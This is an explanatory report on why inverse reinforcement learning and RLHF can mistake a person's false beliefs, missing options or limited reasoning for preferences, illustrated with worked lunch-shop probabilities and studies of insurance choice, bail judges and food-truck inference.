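# How mistakes about what a person knew or could do lead AI systems to infer the wrong values

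## What does it mean to mistake ignorance or a lack of options for a choice?

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what people want from what they do and say, so that AI systems can act accordingly. It is appealing mostly because the alternative, writing down what people want as a formal objective, is difficult. Skalse and Abate point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) that nobody knows how to specify "grasp this object safely" or "always speak politely" without leaving a machine some unintended way to satisfy the wording. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes it a principle of AI design that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

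Behaviour is only indirect evidence of what a person values, because it also depends on what the person believes and can do. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who overlooked the false belief would conclude that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and would probably predict her later meals badly. Beck argues against the view, popular among economists, that preferences are just patterns in choices. Models of consumer choice usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about the options. Outside economics, people correct for one another's errors all the time. They do this using what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute wants, knowledge and beliefs, including false ones, to others.

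Abilities matter in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of learning values from behaviour, note that a system which wrongly assumes a person can take some action may infer that the person cares a great deal about not taking it. If the system's assumptions about the person's beliefs and abilities are wrong and fixed in advance, it can explain the behaviour only by adjusting its estimate of the person's values.

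### From behaviour to values

In this report, the learner is the system that infers a person's values. Its data are mostly demonstrations, in which a person (the demonstrator) does a task while the learner observes, and comparisons, in which a person looks at two outcomes and picks the better one. The learner tries to use either kind of data to recover a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it.

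Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies a similar idea to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate answers that people wrote. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its starting point. In one pair from the survey, the first answer names Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa, and the second, which the rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and notes that this may have changed. A rater who thought Zuma was still president might well have picked the first answer, and developers would then have fitted the reward model to a factual error as if it were a preference.

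Getting from behaviour to values takes an assumption about how a person's values produce the person's behaviour. This assumption is the behavioural model. The most common one in AI is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write it as

P(c) ∝ exp(β × value of c)

P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, and the value of c is the value the person expects from it. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probability itself is exp(β × value of c) divided by the sum of the same expression over every option in the choice set, which contains the options that the person could take and was aware of. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice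 is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that Liu and colleagues give for raters' comparisons, in which the probability depends only on the difference between the two values.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of behaviour can be treated as choices from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between the two outcomes shown. A demonstration is a choice among all the actions the demonstrator could have shown. Even switching a robot off is a choice, since the person could have let it run. The learner then updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that a person with those values would have made the observed choice. Jeon and colleagues warn that when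 nobody has listed the options explicitly, the learner may have the choice set wrong, which may make its inferences less accurate.

In the formula, a person's beliefs affect the expected value of each option, and their abilities determine which options are in the choice set. The assumed behavioural model is misspecified if it differs from how the person really behaves. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone can remove misspecification completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

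### Two lunch shops

A woman buys lunch at shop X every day and never at shop Y. Both shops are open. The learner considers whether she prefers X, with values of 2 for X and 1 for Y, or prefers Y, with the values reversed. It starts with even odds and assumes β = 1.

Take first a naive learner, which assumes that she knows Y is open. If she prefers X, the probability that she goes there on a given day is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.389 / 10.107 = 0.731. If she prefers Y, the probability that she goes to X anyway is e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.269. After one lunch at X the probability that she prefers X is therefore

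(0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.73

Each further lunch multiplies the odds by 0.731 / 0.269, which is e. After ten lunches the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,026 to 1, and the probability is 0.99995.

Now take a learner that gives a 50% chance to her wrongly believing, throughout, that Y is closed. If she believes that, X is the only shop in her choice set and she goes there with probability 1, whichever shop she would rather eat at. The learner has four hypotheses, each with a prior of one quarter:

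| Hypothesis | Probability of one lunch at X | Probability of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers X, knows Y is open | 0.731 | 0.0436 |
| Prefers Y, knows Y is open | 0.269 | 0.000002 |
| Prefers X, thinks Y is closed | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers Y, thinks Y is closed | 1 | 1 |

The equal priors cancel, so after one lunch the probability that she prefers X is (0.731 + 1) / 3 = 0.58. After ten it is (0.0436 + 1) / 2.0436 = 0.51, and the probability that she thinks Y is closed is 2 / 2.0436 = 0.98. The estimate of her preference rises slightly at first, to 0.59 after two lunches, and then falls back towards one half. With a free choice and β = 1, she would go to Y about one day in four even if she liked X better. Ten lunches in a row at X therefore suggest that she was not choosing between the shops, and if she wasn't, the lunches are no evidence of which she prefers.

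The arithmetic is the same if the obstacle is physical rather than a belief. Suppose she knows that Y is open but uses a wheelchair, and Y is up a flight of steps. Her choice set again contains only X, so the probability of a lunch at X is again 1. An observer can't tell from ten receipts from X which obstacle she faces, but the difference matters for helping her, since telling her that Y is open would be useless when steps are the obstacle.

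Suppose that she prefers Y but thinks it is closed. The naive learner gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.73 on the first day, and more data raised that to 0.99995 by the tenth. If an assistant acted on this conclusion and ordered from X every day, she would lose one unit of value per lunch. Regret is this loss from acting on the inferred reward function instead of a better-founded one. The naive learner had one clue that it was wrong, because it predicted that she would occasionally go to Y and she never did. But if its designers had let it estimate β as well, it could have raised β until the mismatch disappeared, and kept the wrong preference.

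The learner that allowed for a false belief did not find the right answer either. It ended up close to even odds, which is all the evidence supports. Its 50% prior on the false belief is generous, but even with a prior of 1%, the probability that she prefers X is only 0.84 after ten lunches and 0.54 after twenty. More lunches of the same kind would not settle what she prefers. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer, and Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general.

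### Random and systematic error

The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes, but it copes badly with this one because of the kind of mistake it allows for. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws the standard distinction between random and systematic error in labels that people or machines attach to texts. Random error varies unpredictably from item to item and has no consistent direction, while systematic error departs from the truth in a consistent and predictable way.

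Random error does little lasting damage if the learner has enough data. Suppose the woman knows both shops are open, prefers Y, and over ten days goes to Y seven times and to X three times. The naive learner multiplies the odds in favour of Y by e seven times and divides them by e three times, which leaves e⁴, or about 55 to 1, a probability of 0.98 for the right answer. Even a wrong guess about how random her choices are does limited harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for demonstrators who fit the Boltzmann pattern, such a guess only rescales the inferred reward function. If her true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers her values of 2 and 1 as 4 and 2, in the same order.

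A lasting false belief biases every choice in the same direction. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can walk to work by several routes and takes a longer one four days in a row. If the learner already knows that the commuter wants the shortest walk, the usual Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on day five, because it treats each deviation as independent of the last. But people repeat their deviations, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited capacity to think things through. If the learner doesn't already know the commuter's values, the obvious explanation for the repetition is that the commuter prefers the longer route.

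A model can predict a person's behavior accurately and still be wrong about what they value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette and still wrongly infer that the smoker doesn't want to quit.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of this sort of error. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. A rational person would do it at once or never. One model assumed that Alice acted optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the final day, the model attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate jumped back to roughly where it began. A second model allowed for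 Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Some errors are systematic for a while and then fade. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what is good for them, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. They prove that if the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, a learner can do nearly as well by treating the latest choice as the best one. From that assumption alone, no method can guarantee to recover how much the person values each option. The first result does not apply to the woman at shop X if she prefers Y and never discovers that it is open, because her loss stays at one unit per lunch.

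Disagreement between raters isn't always noise, since variation in labels often has structure, according to the research that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews. Raters who share a misconception will also agree with one another, so agreement doesn't guarantee that their labels are good. *A Methodological Guide* warns that labelling errors can bias later analysis even when accuracy and agreement are high.

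### What a learner can overlook

False beliefs are the most familiar source of systematic error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. They also mention a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. That person may falsely believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation points to different values. Background knowledge can sometimes help us choose between explanations. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* (2008) considers a person who accepts worse odds to bet that a coin will land differently from its recent flips. This person is much more likely to think the other side is due than to have a taste for change.

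Failing to notice an option differs from having a false belief about it, because the person has no belief about it. A shopper who walks past the peanuts without seeing them has not rejected them. Physical limits also remove options, and they can keep some people out of the data altogether. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an AI system trained on records of clicks and scrolling learns nothing about people who can hardly use a computer.

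A person may also know the facts, have every option open and still be unable to work out which is best. Chess is a clear example, since both players can see the whole board. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) assumes that human players all want to win and tries to infer the limits on their thinking from their moves. Those limits are tighter in blitz chess, where players have little time per move. A learner that assumed players had unlimited foresight would have to conclude that someone who blundered a queen wanted to lose it.

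Raters may also be unable to check the work they are judging, because they cannot see all the relevant facts (partial observability) or lack the time or skill to find the faults. Extra effort can also discourage them from correcting errors. In an experiment on people reviewing labels suggested by an AI system, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that participants corrected significantly fewer of the system's errors when they had to supply the right answer for each label they marked as wrong. These participants were partly reluctant, not simply unable, to make corrections, but a learner that counted every uncorrected label as approved would be mistaken in either case.

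## Can behaviour alone reveal both what someone believed and what they wanted?

Ten lunches at shop X could not settle which shop the woman preferred, and neither could a complete list of what she would do in every possible situation, which computer scientists call a policy. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that many different combinations of values and errors fit any policy perfectly.

### One policy, five explanations

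Mindermann and Armstrong split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's false beliefs, biases and limits. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy π:

p(R) = π

The learner knows π and has to work out both p and R.

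Suppose the woman goes to X on ordinary days, when nobody mentions shop Y, but goes to Y on days when a friend tells her it is open. Most people would say that she prefers Y and had thought it was closed. That explanation is the first row below, but four other pairs of planner and reward function produce the same choices.

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant would order for her |
|---|---|---|
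| Picks the better of the shops she thinks are open, and thinks Y is closed unless told otherwise | Y is worth 1, X is worth 0 | Y every day |
| Fully rational: picks whatever has the highest reward | 1 for X on ordinary days and for Y on the other days, 0 otherwise | X on ordinary days, Y on the others |
| Fully anti-rational: picks whatever has the lowest reward | −1 for X on ordinary days and for Y on the other days, 0 otherwise | Y on ordinary days, X on the others |
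| Indifferent: goes to X on ordinary days and Y on the others, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Picks the worse of the shops she thinks are open, and thinks Y is closed unless told otherwise | Y is worth −1, X is worth 0 | X every day |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs degenerate. They also prove, more generally than the table shows, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

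Mindermann and Armstrong cite an earlier result about an assistant that knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose one shop is worth 1 to the woman, the other is worth 0, and the assistant has no idea which is which. If it tosses a coin each day, it loses half a unit per lunch on average. A rule that favours one shop loses more if she prefers the other.

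Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity in IRL, which remains even when the learner has the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse it in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For instance, two reward functions can make the same policy optimal, and data from several environments can narrow the choice between them. Data from more environments can't distinguish the five explanations above, because all five predict the same behaviour in every situation.

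### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Any set of observations fits countless theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong ask whether this rule would identify the true planner and reward function. They measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

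No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, because one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", recovers the policy from the pair. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. A programmer can write down the indifferent pair using only the policy and a zero, and the rational pair using the policy and an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. A realistic account of a person has to contain much more, including what she wants, what she believes and how strongly each bias affects her.

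The last row of the table shows a separate problem. It reverses the sign of the rewards in the sensible explanation and has the planner look for the worst option instead of the best. These changes add very little to the program, so preferring simpler explanations hardly helps us tell whether the woman likes or dislikes Y.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible, but they only conjecture that the realistic pair is more complex. One reason they give is that real biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include how strong such effects are. The two also point out that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions,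 disagree about what is rational, so the policy alone doesn't contain the answer. The conjecture seems plausible for people. It might fail for a very simple agent, but the reversed pair would still be a problem.

The ways to avoid this result look artificial. Someone could invent a programming language in which the realistic pair can be written as a single character, so the proof covers only languages in which operations like flipping a sign are short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't avoid the result. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them.

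### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He gives the learner unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asks it to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is the easy version because no real learner has either advantage, but Christiano still considers it wide open.

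Christiano argues that machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a complete table of what a person would do in every situation is already perfectly accurate. A system that acted on the table would imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it would need a model of the person's errors to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano suspects that writing such a model is about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also doubts that there is a neutral way to identify the person's goal by examining the brain, because the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, rather than what the person wants.

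Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Route planning is a good example. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%. Christiano doubts the same approach could work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain.

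### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which people reason perfectly and only their beliefs are unknown. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness.

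Manski imagines six types of proposer, who combine two sets of values with three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept. With $100 to divide, they would make these offers:

| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Offer if the proposer only wants money | Offer if the proposer cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
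| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $100 | $50 | $67 |

If the proposer in the bottom row who only wants money offers c dollars, the expected payoff is (100 − c) × c/100, which is highest at c = 50. Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four don't care about fairness at all.

Even perfectly consistent choices would not reveal both what someone believed and what they wanted. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. But only the product of value and probability affects the choice. Suppose a farmer choosing crop insurance thinks there is a 10% chance of hail, and money is worth three times as much to her in a year with hail. A dollar in such a year then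 has a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and a dollar in any other year has a weight of 0.9. If she instead thinks the chance is 25% and values money equally in all years, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The ratio is one to three in both cases, so she would choose the same insurance from any list of policies.

Savage derived a single set of probabilities by assuming that an outcome is equally valuable whatever else happens. Economists call utility state-dependent when this assumption fails, as it does for a farmer who needs money more after a hailstorm. Manski adds that Savage's axioms don't restrict what people expect, so a person can satisfy all of them and still be badly wrong about the world.

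Choices over time also depend on patience. Suppose someone turns down a training course that costs $1,000 now and would raise next year's pay by $2,000 if it worked. She may think it has a 40% chance of working, which makes the course worth $800 to her. Or she may think it has an 80% chance but count next year's money at half its value, which also makes the course worth $800. Economists analyse such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that these models can't recover people's values unless the researcher first fixes the discount rate, the distribution of random influences on choice, and the present and future value of one reference option.

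Rawat and Rust show that these economic models and IRL share much of their mathematics. Both assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, and under standard assumptions both lead to the Boltzmann formula. But the two fields can interpret the formula differently. AI researchers often treat a departure from the best option as an error, while in the economic models the person is responding rationally to something the researcher can't see. If the woman usually goes to X and one day goes to Y, an AI researcher might treat the trip as a mistake, while an economist would assume that Y suited her better that day. We can't tell from receipts alone which of them is right, because the formula gives the same probabilities under both interpretations.

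Manski finds it implausible to assume, as economists usually do, that people's expectations are correct. A teenager trying to estimate how much college would raise their income faces the same difficulties as the labour economists who study the question, and those economists disagree with one another. If a researcher wrongly assumes that young people consider their own ability when they estimate the benefits of schooling, the researcher may also wrongly conclude that they don't care about those benefits.

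### Unknown world models

In familiar situations, a learner can predict what people will do without separating their beliefs from their values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines prediction in new situations, where the agent is an AI system. The paper assumes that an observer can see the system's decisions and how much reward each one brings, and that the system always takes the best option according to its world model, its internal picture of what causes what. The observer lacks only the world model.

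Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments whose results depend partly on blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how well each treatment works for ordinary patients. Then it meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit everything the observer has seen so far. In one, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first would succeed for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer knows the system's goal and knows that it chooses well, but can't predict which treatment it will pick.

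Bellot and colleagues derive limits on how strongly an agent could prefer one option to another in a new situation. These limits are sometimes tight enough to predict that the agent won't choose a particular option. Roughly speaking, this is easier when the circumstances of the new situation were already common in the data. The mathematics applies to any agent whose decisions a causal model can represent. For value learning, this means that even if the learner has a person's values right, the person may make a surprising choice in a new situation because of a belief that didn't affect their earlier choices.

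### What breaks the tie

Two assumptions are enough to choose between the five explanations of the woman's lunches. First, suppose hearing that Y is open changes her beliefs but not her tastes. This rules out the fully rational and fully anti-rational explanations, because in both, her preference between the shops switches when the friend speaks. Second, suppose she tends to pick the shop she likes best out of those she thinks are open. This rules out the indifferent planner and the reversed one. The remaining explanation is that she prefers Y and didn't know it was open.

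Neither assumption follows from her behaviour. If the friend had said that Y was open and that everyone from the office was going there, the first assumption would be doubtful, since she might have gone to be with her colleagues. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative, because they include a view about what counts as approximately rational. They note that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, although they still disagree about plenty of cases.

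A poker example from the same paper suggests two other sources of evidence. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob plays very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning cards. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite motives, depending on what she believes about Bob's hand.

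An observer could wait for a hand in which Alice knows what Bob is holding. This would change what she knows but presumably not what she wants. The observer could also look at her reasoning directly. If Alice were a computer program, it would help to know whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would first have to know what the parts of the program represented, and Mindermann and Armstrong point out that this is even harder with a human brain.

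### Asking people what they believe

Another option is to ask people what they believe. Manski concludes that economists can't infer much from choices alone when people have incomplete information, and recommends asking people for probabilities. Since the early 1990s, survey researchers have asked people, for example, what they expect to earn and how likely they think they are to lose their job or be a victim of crime.

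In the ultimatum game, knowing what a proposer believed would sometimes reveal what they wanted. If a researcher knew that the proposer held the belief in the top row of the table, an offer of $25 would indicate that the proposer only wanted money, and an offer of $50 would indicate concern for fairness. The two motives also lead to different offers in the bottom row. In the middle row, both types of proposer offer $50, so even a researcher who knew the proposer's beliefs perfectly would need to see another choice in which the two motives led to different offers.

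Stated probabilities also have limits. Manski mostly takes them as faithful reports of what people believe, but he considers that some beliefs may be too vague for a single number and suggests letting people give a range. A researcher who wants to predict behaviour in new circumstances may also need to know how people would form expectations under those circumstances.

Handel and Kolstad (2015), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, used a survey to measure how much ignorance can look like a preference. At the firm they studied, more than 50,000 employees chose between two health plans that covered the same doctors and treatments. The comprehensive plan cost more up front but protected employees better against large bills. The other had lower premiums and a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance contributes. Many employees chose the comprehensive plan even though they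 could have expected to save a lot of money with the other one, with little risk of a large loss. Judging by these choices alone, they seemed very averse to risk.

Soon after employees chose their plans, Handel and Kolstad sent a survey to a random sample of 4,500 of them and linked the answers to their plan choices and medical claims. About 20% wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave them access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. On average, employees with the false belief gave up $2,267 more by choosing the comprehensive plan than correctly informed employees did.

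Handel and Kolstad's 2013 working paper expresses the estimates of risk aversion as a gamble with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing some smaller amount. Someone who didn't mind risk at all would accept a possible loss of up to $1,000. For the average employee, the largest acceptable loss depended on what the model took into account:

| What the model includes | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
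| Plan choices and health risks | $367 |
| The same, plus inertia | $812 |
| All the measured obstacles, including what employees knew and how much hassle they expected | $913 |

The biggest change came from inertia, the tendency to stay with last year's plan. Handel and Kolstad could estimate it without the survey by comparing new employees with existing ones. The survey then closed a little over half of the remaining gap between $812 and $1,000.

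The firm later withdrew the comprehensive plan. According to the full model, the extra risk from such a change would cost employees an average of $62 each. The estimate was $148 when the model left out the survey data, and $511 when it also left out inertia. An employer relying on the simplest model could easily have kept an expensive plan because it mistook employees' confusion for aversion to risk.

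These results warrant caution. Employees answered the survey after making their choices, so some may have learned about their plan by using it, or given answers that justified their decision. Handel and Kolstad ran checks for both. They also had to assume that a false belief about a plan affects whether someone chooses it but not how good it is for them. This seems right for a mistake about which doctors a plan covers, but it is less clear for hassle. Time spent on paperwork is a real burden, although people may overestimate it, so Handel and Kolstad considered cases in which hassle affects welfare and cases in which it doesn't. In other settings, ignoring what people know could make them look less risk-averse than they are.

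### Bail judges

Sometimes nobody can ask people what they believed or wanted, or the answers would be unreliable. In New York City, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial based on how likely the defendants are to miss court dates. If a judge detains someone who looks low-risk on paper, the judge may have misjudged the risk, may take a stricter view of that type of case, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the records.

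Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when decisions can distinguish mistaken beliefs from unusual preferences. The paper begins with a negative result much like Mindermann and Armstrong's. If every recorded fact about a defendant might affect how much a judge minds detaining them, the judge's decisions will generally be consistent with accurate beliefs, however odd those decisions look. The same is true if nothing limits how the detained defendants might have behaved if released, because the judge could have had perfect private information about them.

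Two additions make a test possible. First, the researcher assumes that some facts affect only the judge's estimate of risk. A judge may be more lenient towards young people, for example, but a history of missed court dates matters only because it helps to predict another one. Second, the researcher needs evidence about what the detained defendants would have done if released. Within a court and shift, cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release many people like those whom stricter judges detain. Some defendants stay in jail even under the lenient judges, and by assuming that all of them would have missed court, the researcher gets an upper limit on how many of a stricter judge's detained defendants would have done so.

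A judge with accurate beliefs should release defendants below some level of risk and detain those above it. The level depends on the judge's values. So among defendants who are alike in every way the judge may care about, the following must hold:

highest rate of missed court dates in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit for any detained group

Suppose a judge releases a group of defendants who miss court 40% of the time and detains a group who would have missed it at most 25% of the time. No single risk cut-off explains both decisions, so either the judge is wrong about the risks or the researcher is wrong about what the judge cares about.

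In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who heard 243,118 cases between November 2008 and November 2013. After correction for the number of tests, 24% of the judges failed if no characteristics, or only race, could affect their values directly. The figure was 20% if race and age could, and 32% if race and the seriousness of the charge could. The judges who failed did not distinguish enough between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The largest violations all involved defendants near the top or bottom of the range of predicted risk, and every judge passed when the test was limited to defendants in the middle of that range.

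These percentages are minimums, because a judge can pass the test and still make mistakes that the data can't expose. But some judges might fail because of their preferences, not because they predict badly. For example, certain family circumstances missing from the records might make defendants likelier to miss court and also make judges more reluctant to detain them. The judges' compassion would then look like a prediction mistake. The results also depend on what the researchers assume judges are trying to prevent. At least 64% of the judges failed when Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, and at least 20% failed when they treated missed court dates, violent crime and non-violent crime as separate concerns.

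Finding the mistakes makes it possible to improve on the judges instead of imitating them, as Christiano wanted. Rambachan estimates that an algorithm that took over only the decisions where the test found mistakes would do at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better on a cautious measure of social welfare. An algorithm that took over every decision could do up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight society gives to avoiding detention.

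### How far the impossibility result reaches

Mindermann and Armstrong show that values can't be learned from behaviour without assumptions about the planner, or with simplicity as the only assumption, but they hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. Rambachan's bail study gives some idea of how modest the assumptions can be. It lets every judge have different values and any amount of private information, and restricts only which facts can affect those values directly. With so few restrictions, he can often infer only a range of possible values. For example, a judge who passes the test could have any cut-off between the two sides of the inequality.

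A learner can consider every reward function that is consistent with the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each demonstration or rater's comparison as a constraint that excludes some reward functions. Most existing methods then pick one of the remaining functions arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss, across all the remaining functions, is smallest. They also calculate that loss, so designers can tell when the data are too weak. This protects the person only if the constraints are right, and a slightly wrong assumption about how people choose could exclude their true values.

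Suppose again that lunch from the woman's favourite shop is worth 1 and lunch from the other is worth 0. If the assistant has seen only ordinary days, it can't tell which shop she prefers, so the best it can guarantee is an average loss of 0.5 per lunch. If it then sees her go to Y after the friend tells her it is open, and it accepts the two assumptions about her tastes and choices, it can order from Y and lose nothing.

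## How do people tell a mistake from a preference?

When people infer what someone wanted and believed from that person's actions, they rely on assumptions about tastes and choices. Psychologists have turned some of these assumptions into mathematical models and compared the models' inferences with people's. People separate beliefs from desires quite well in some experiments, but in others they take behaviour at face value even when they know something else could explain it.

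### Food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed adults short animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to his campus, which has only two parking spots for them. As he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck.

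Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, but his preferences follow by elimination if he doesn't walk further than he needs to. There are six ways to rank three trucks. He walked past the Korean truck, which rules out the two rankings that put it first. He then left the Lebanese truck for the Korean one, which rules out the three that put Lebanese above Korean and leaves only Mexican, Korean, Lebanese. He also had no reason to look behind the building unless he thought the Mexican truck might be there.

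Baker and colleagues' model makes this kind of inference with probabilities. It assumes that a person sees whatever is in their line of sight, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then chooses actions according to the Boltzmann formula, with a small cost for each step. For a single action, the model calculates

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

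The vertical bar means "given", and percepts are what the person sees. The last term is the prior, which gives the possible beliefs and desires roughly equal probability. The model also assumes the student's desires stay fixed during an episode while his beliefs can change. The same assumption helped explain why the woman went to shop Y after her friend spoke.

Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with their model and with three simpler ones. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone searching for food carts. They knew which carts the person preferred, and had to work out where the carts were. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

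| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the person knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement, with no beliefs or desires | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row shows the naive learner from the lunch example, which does worse even on desires. A model that can't represent false beliefs has trouble accounting for someone who walks past a truck and then comes back.

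The full model fits beliefs less well than desires, and the movement rule predicts beliefs roughly as well as the full model does. But that rule had ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters instead of following the finer differences in people's answers. The high figure for desires also overstates how well the full model predicts ratings of individual scenarios. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning, and desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios were almost unrelated to those ratings (0.07).

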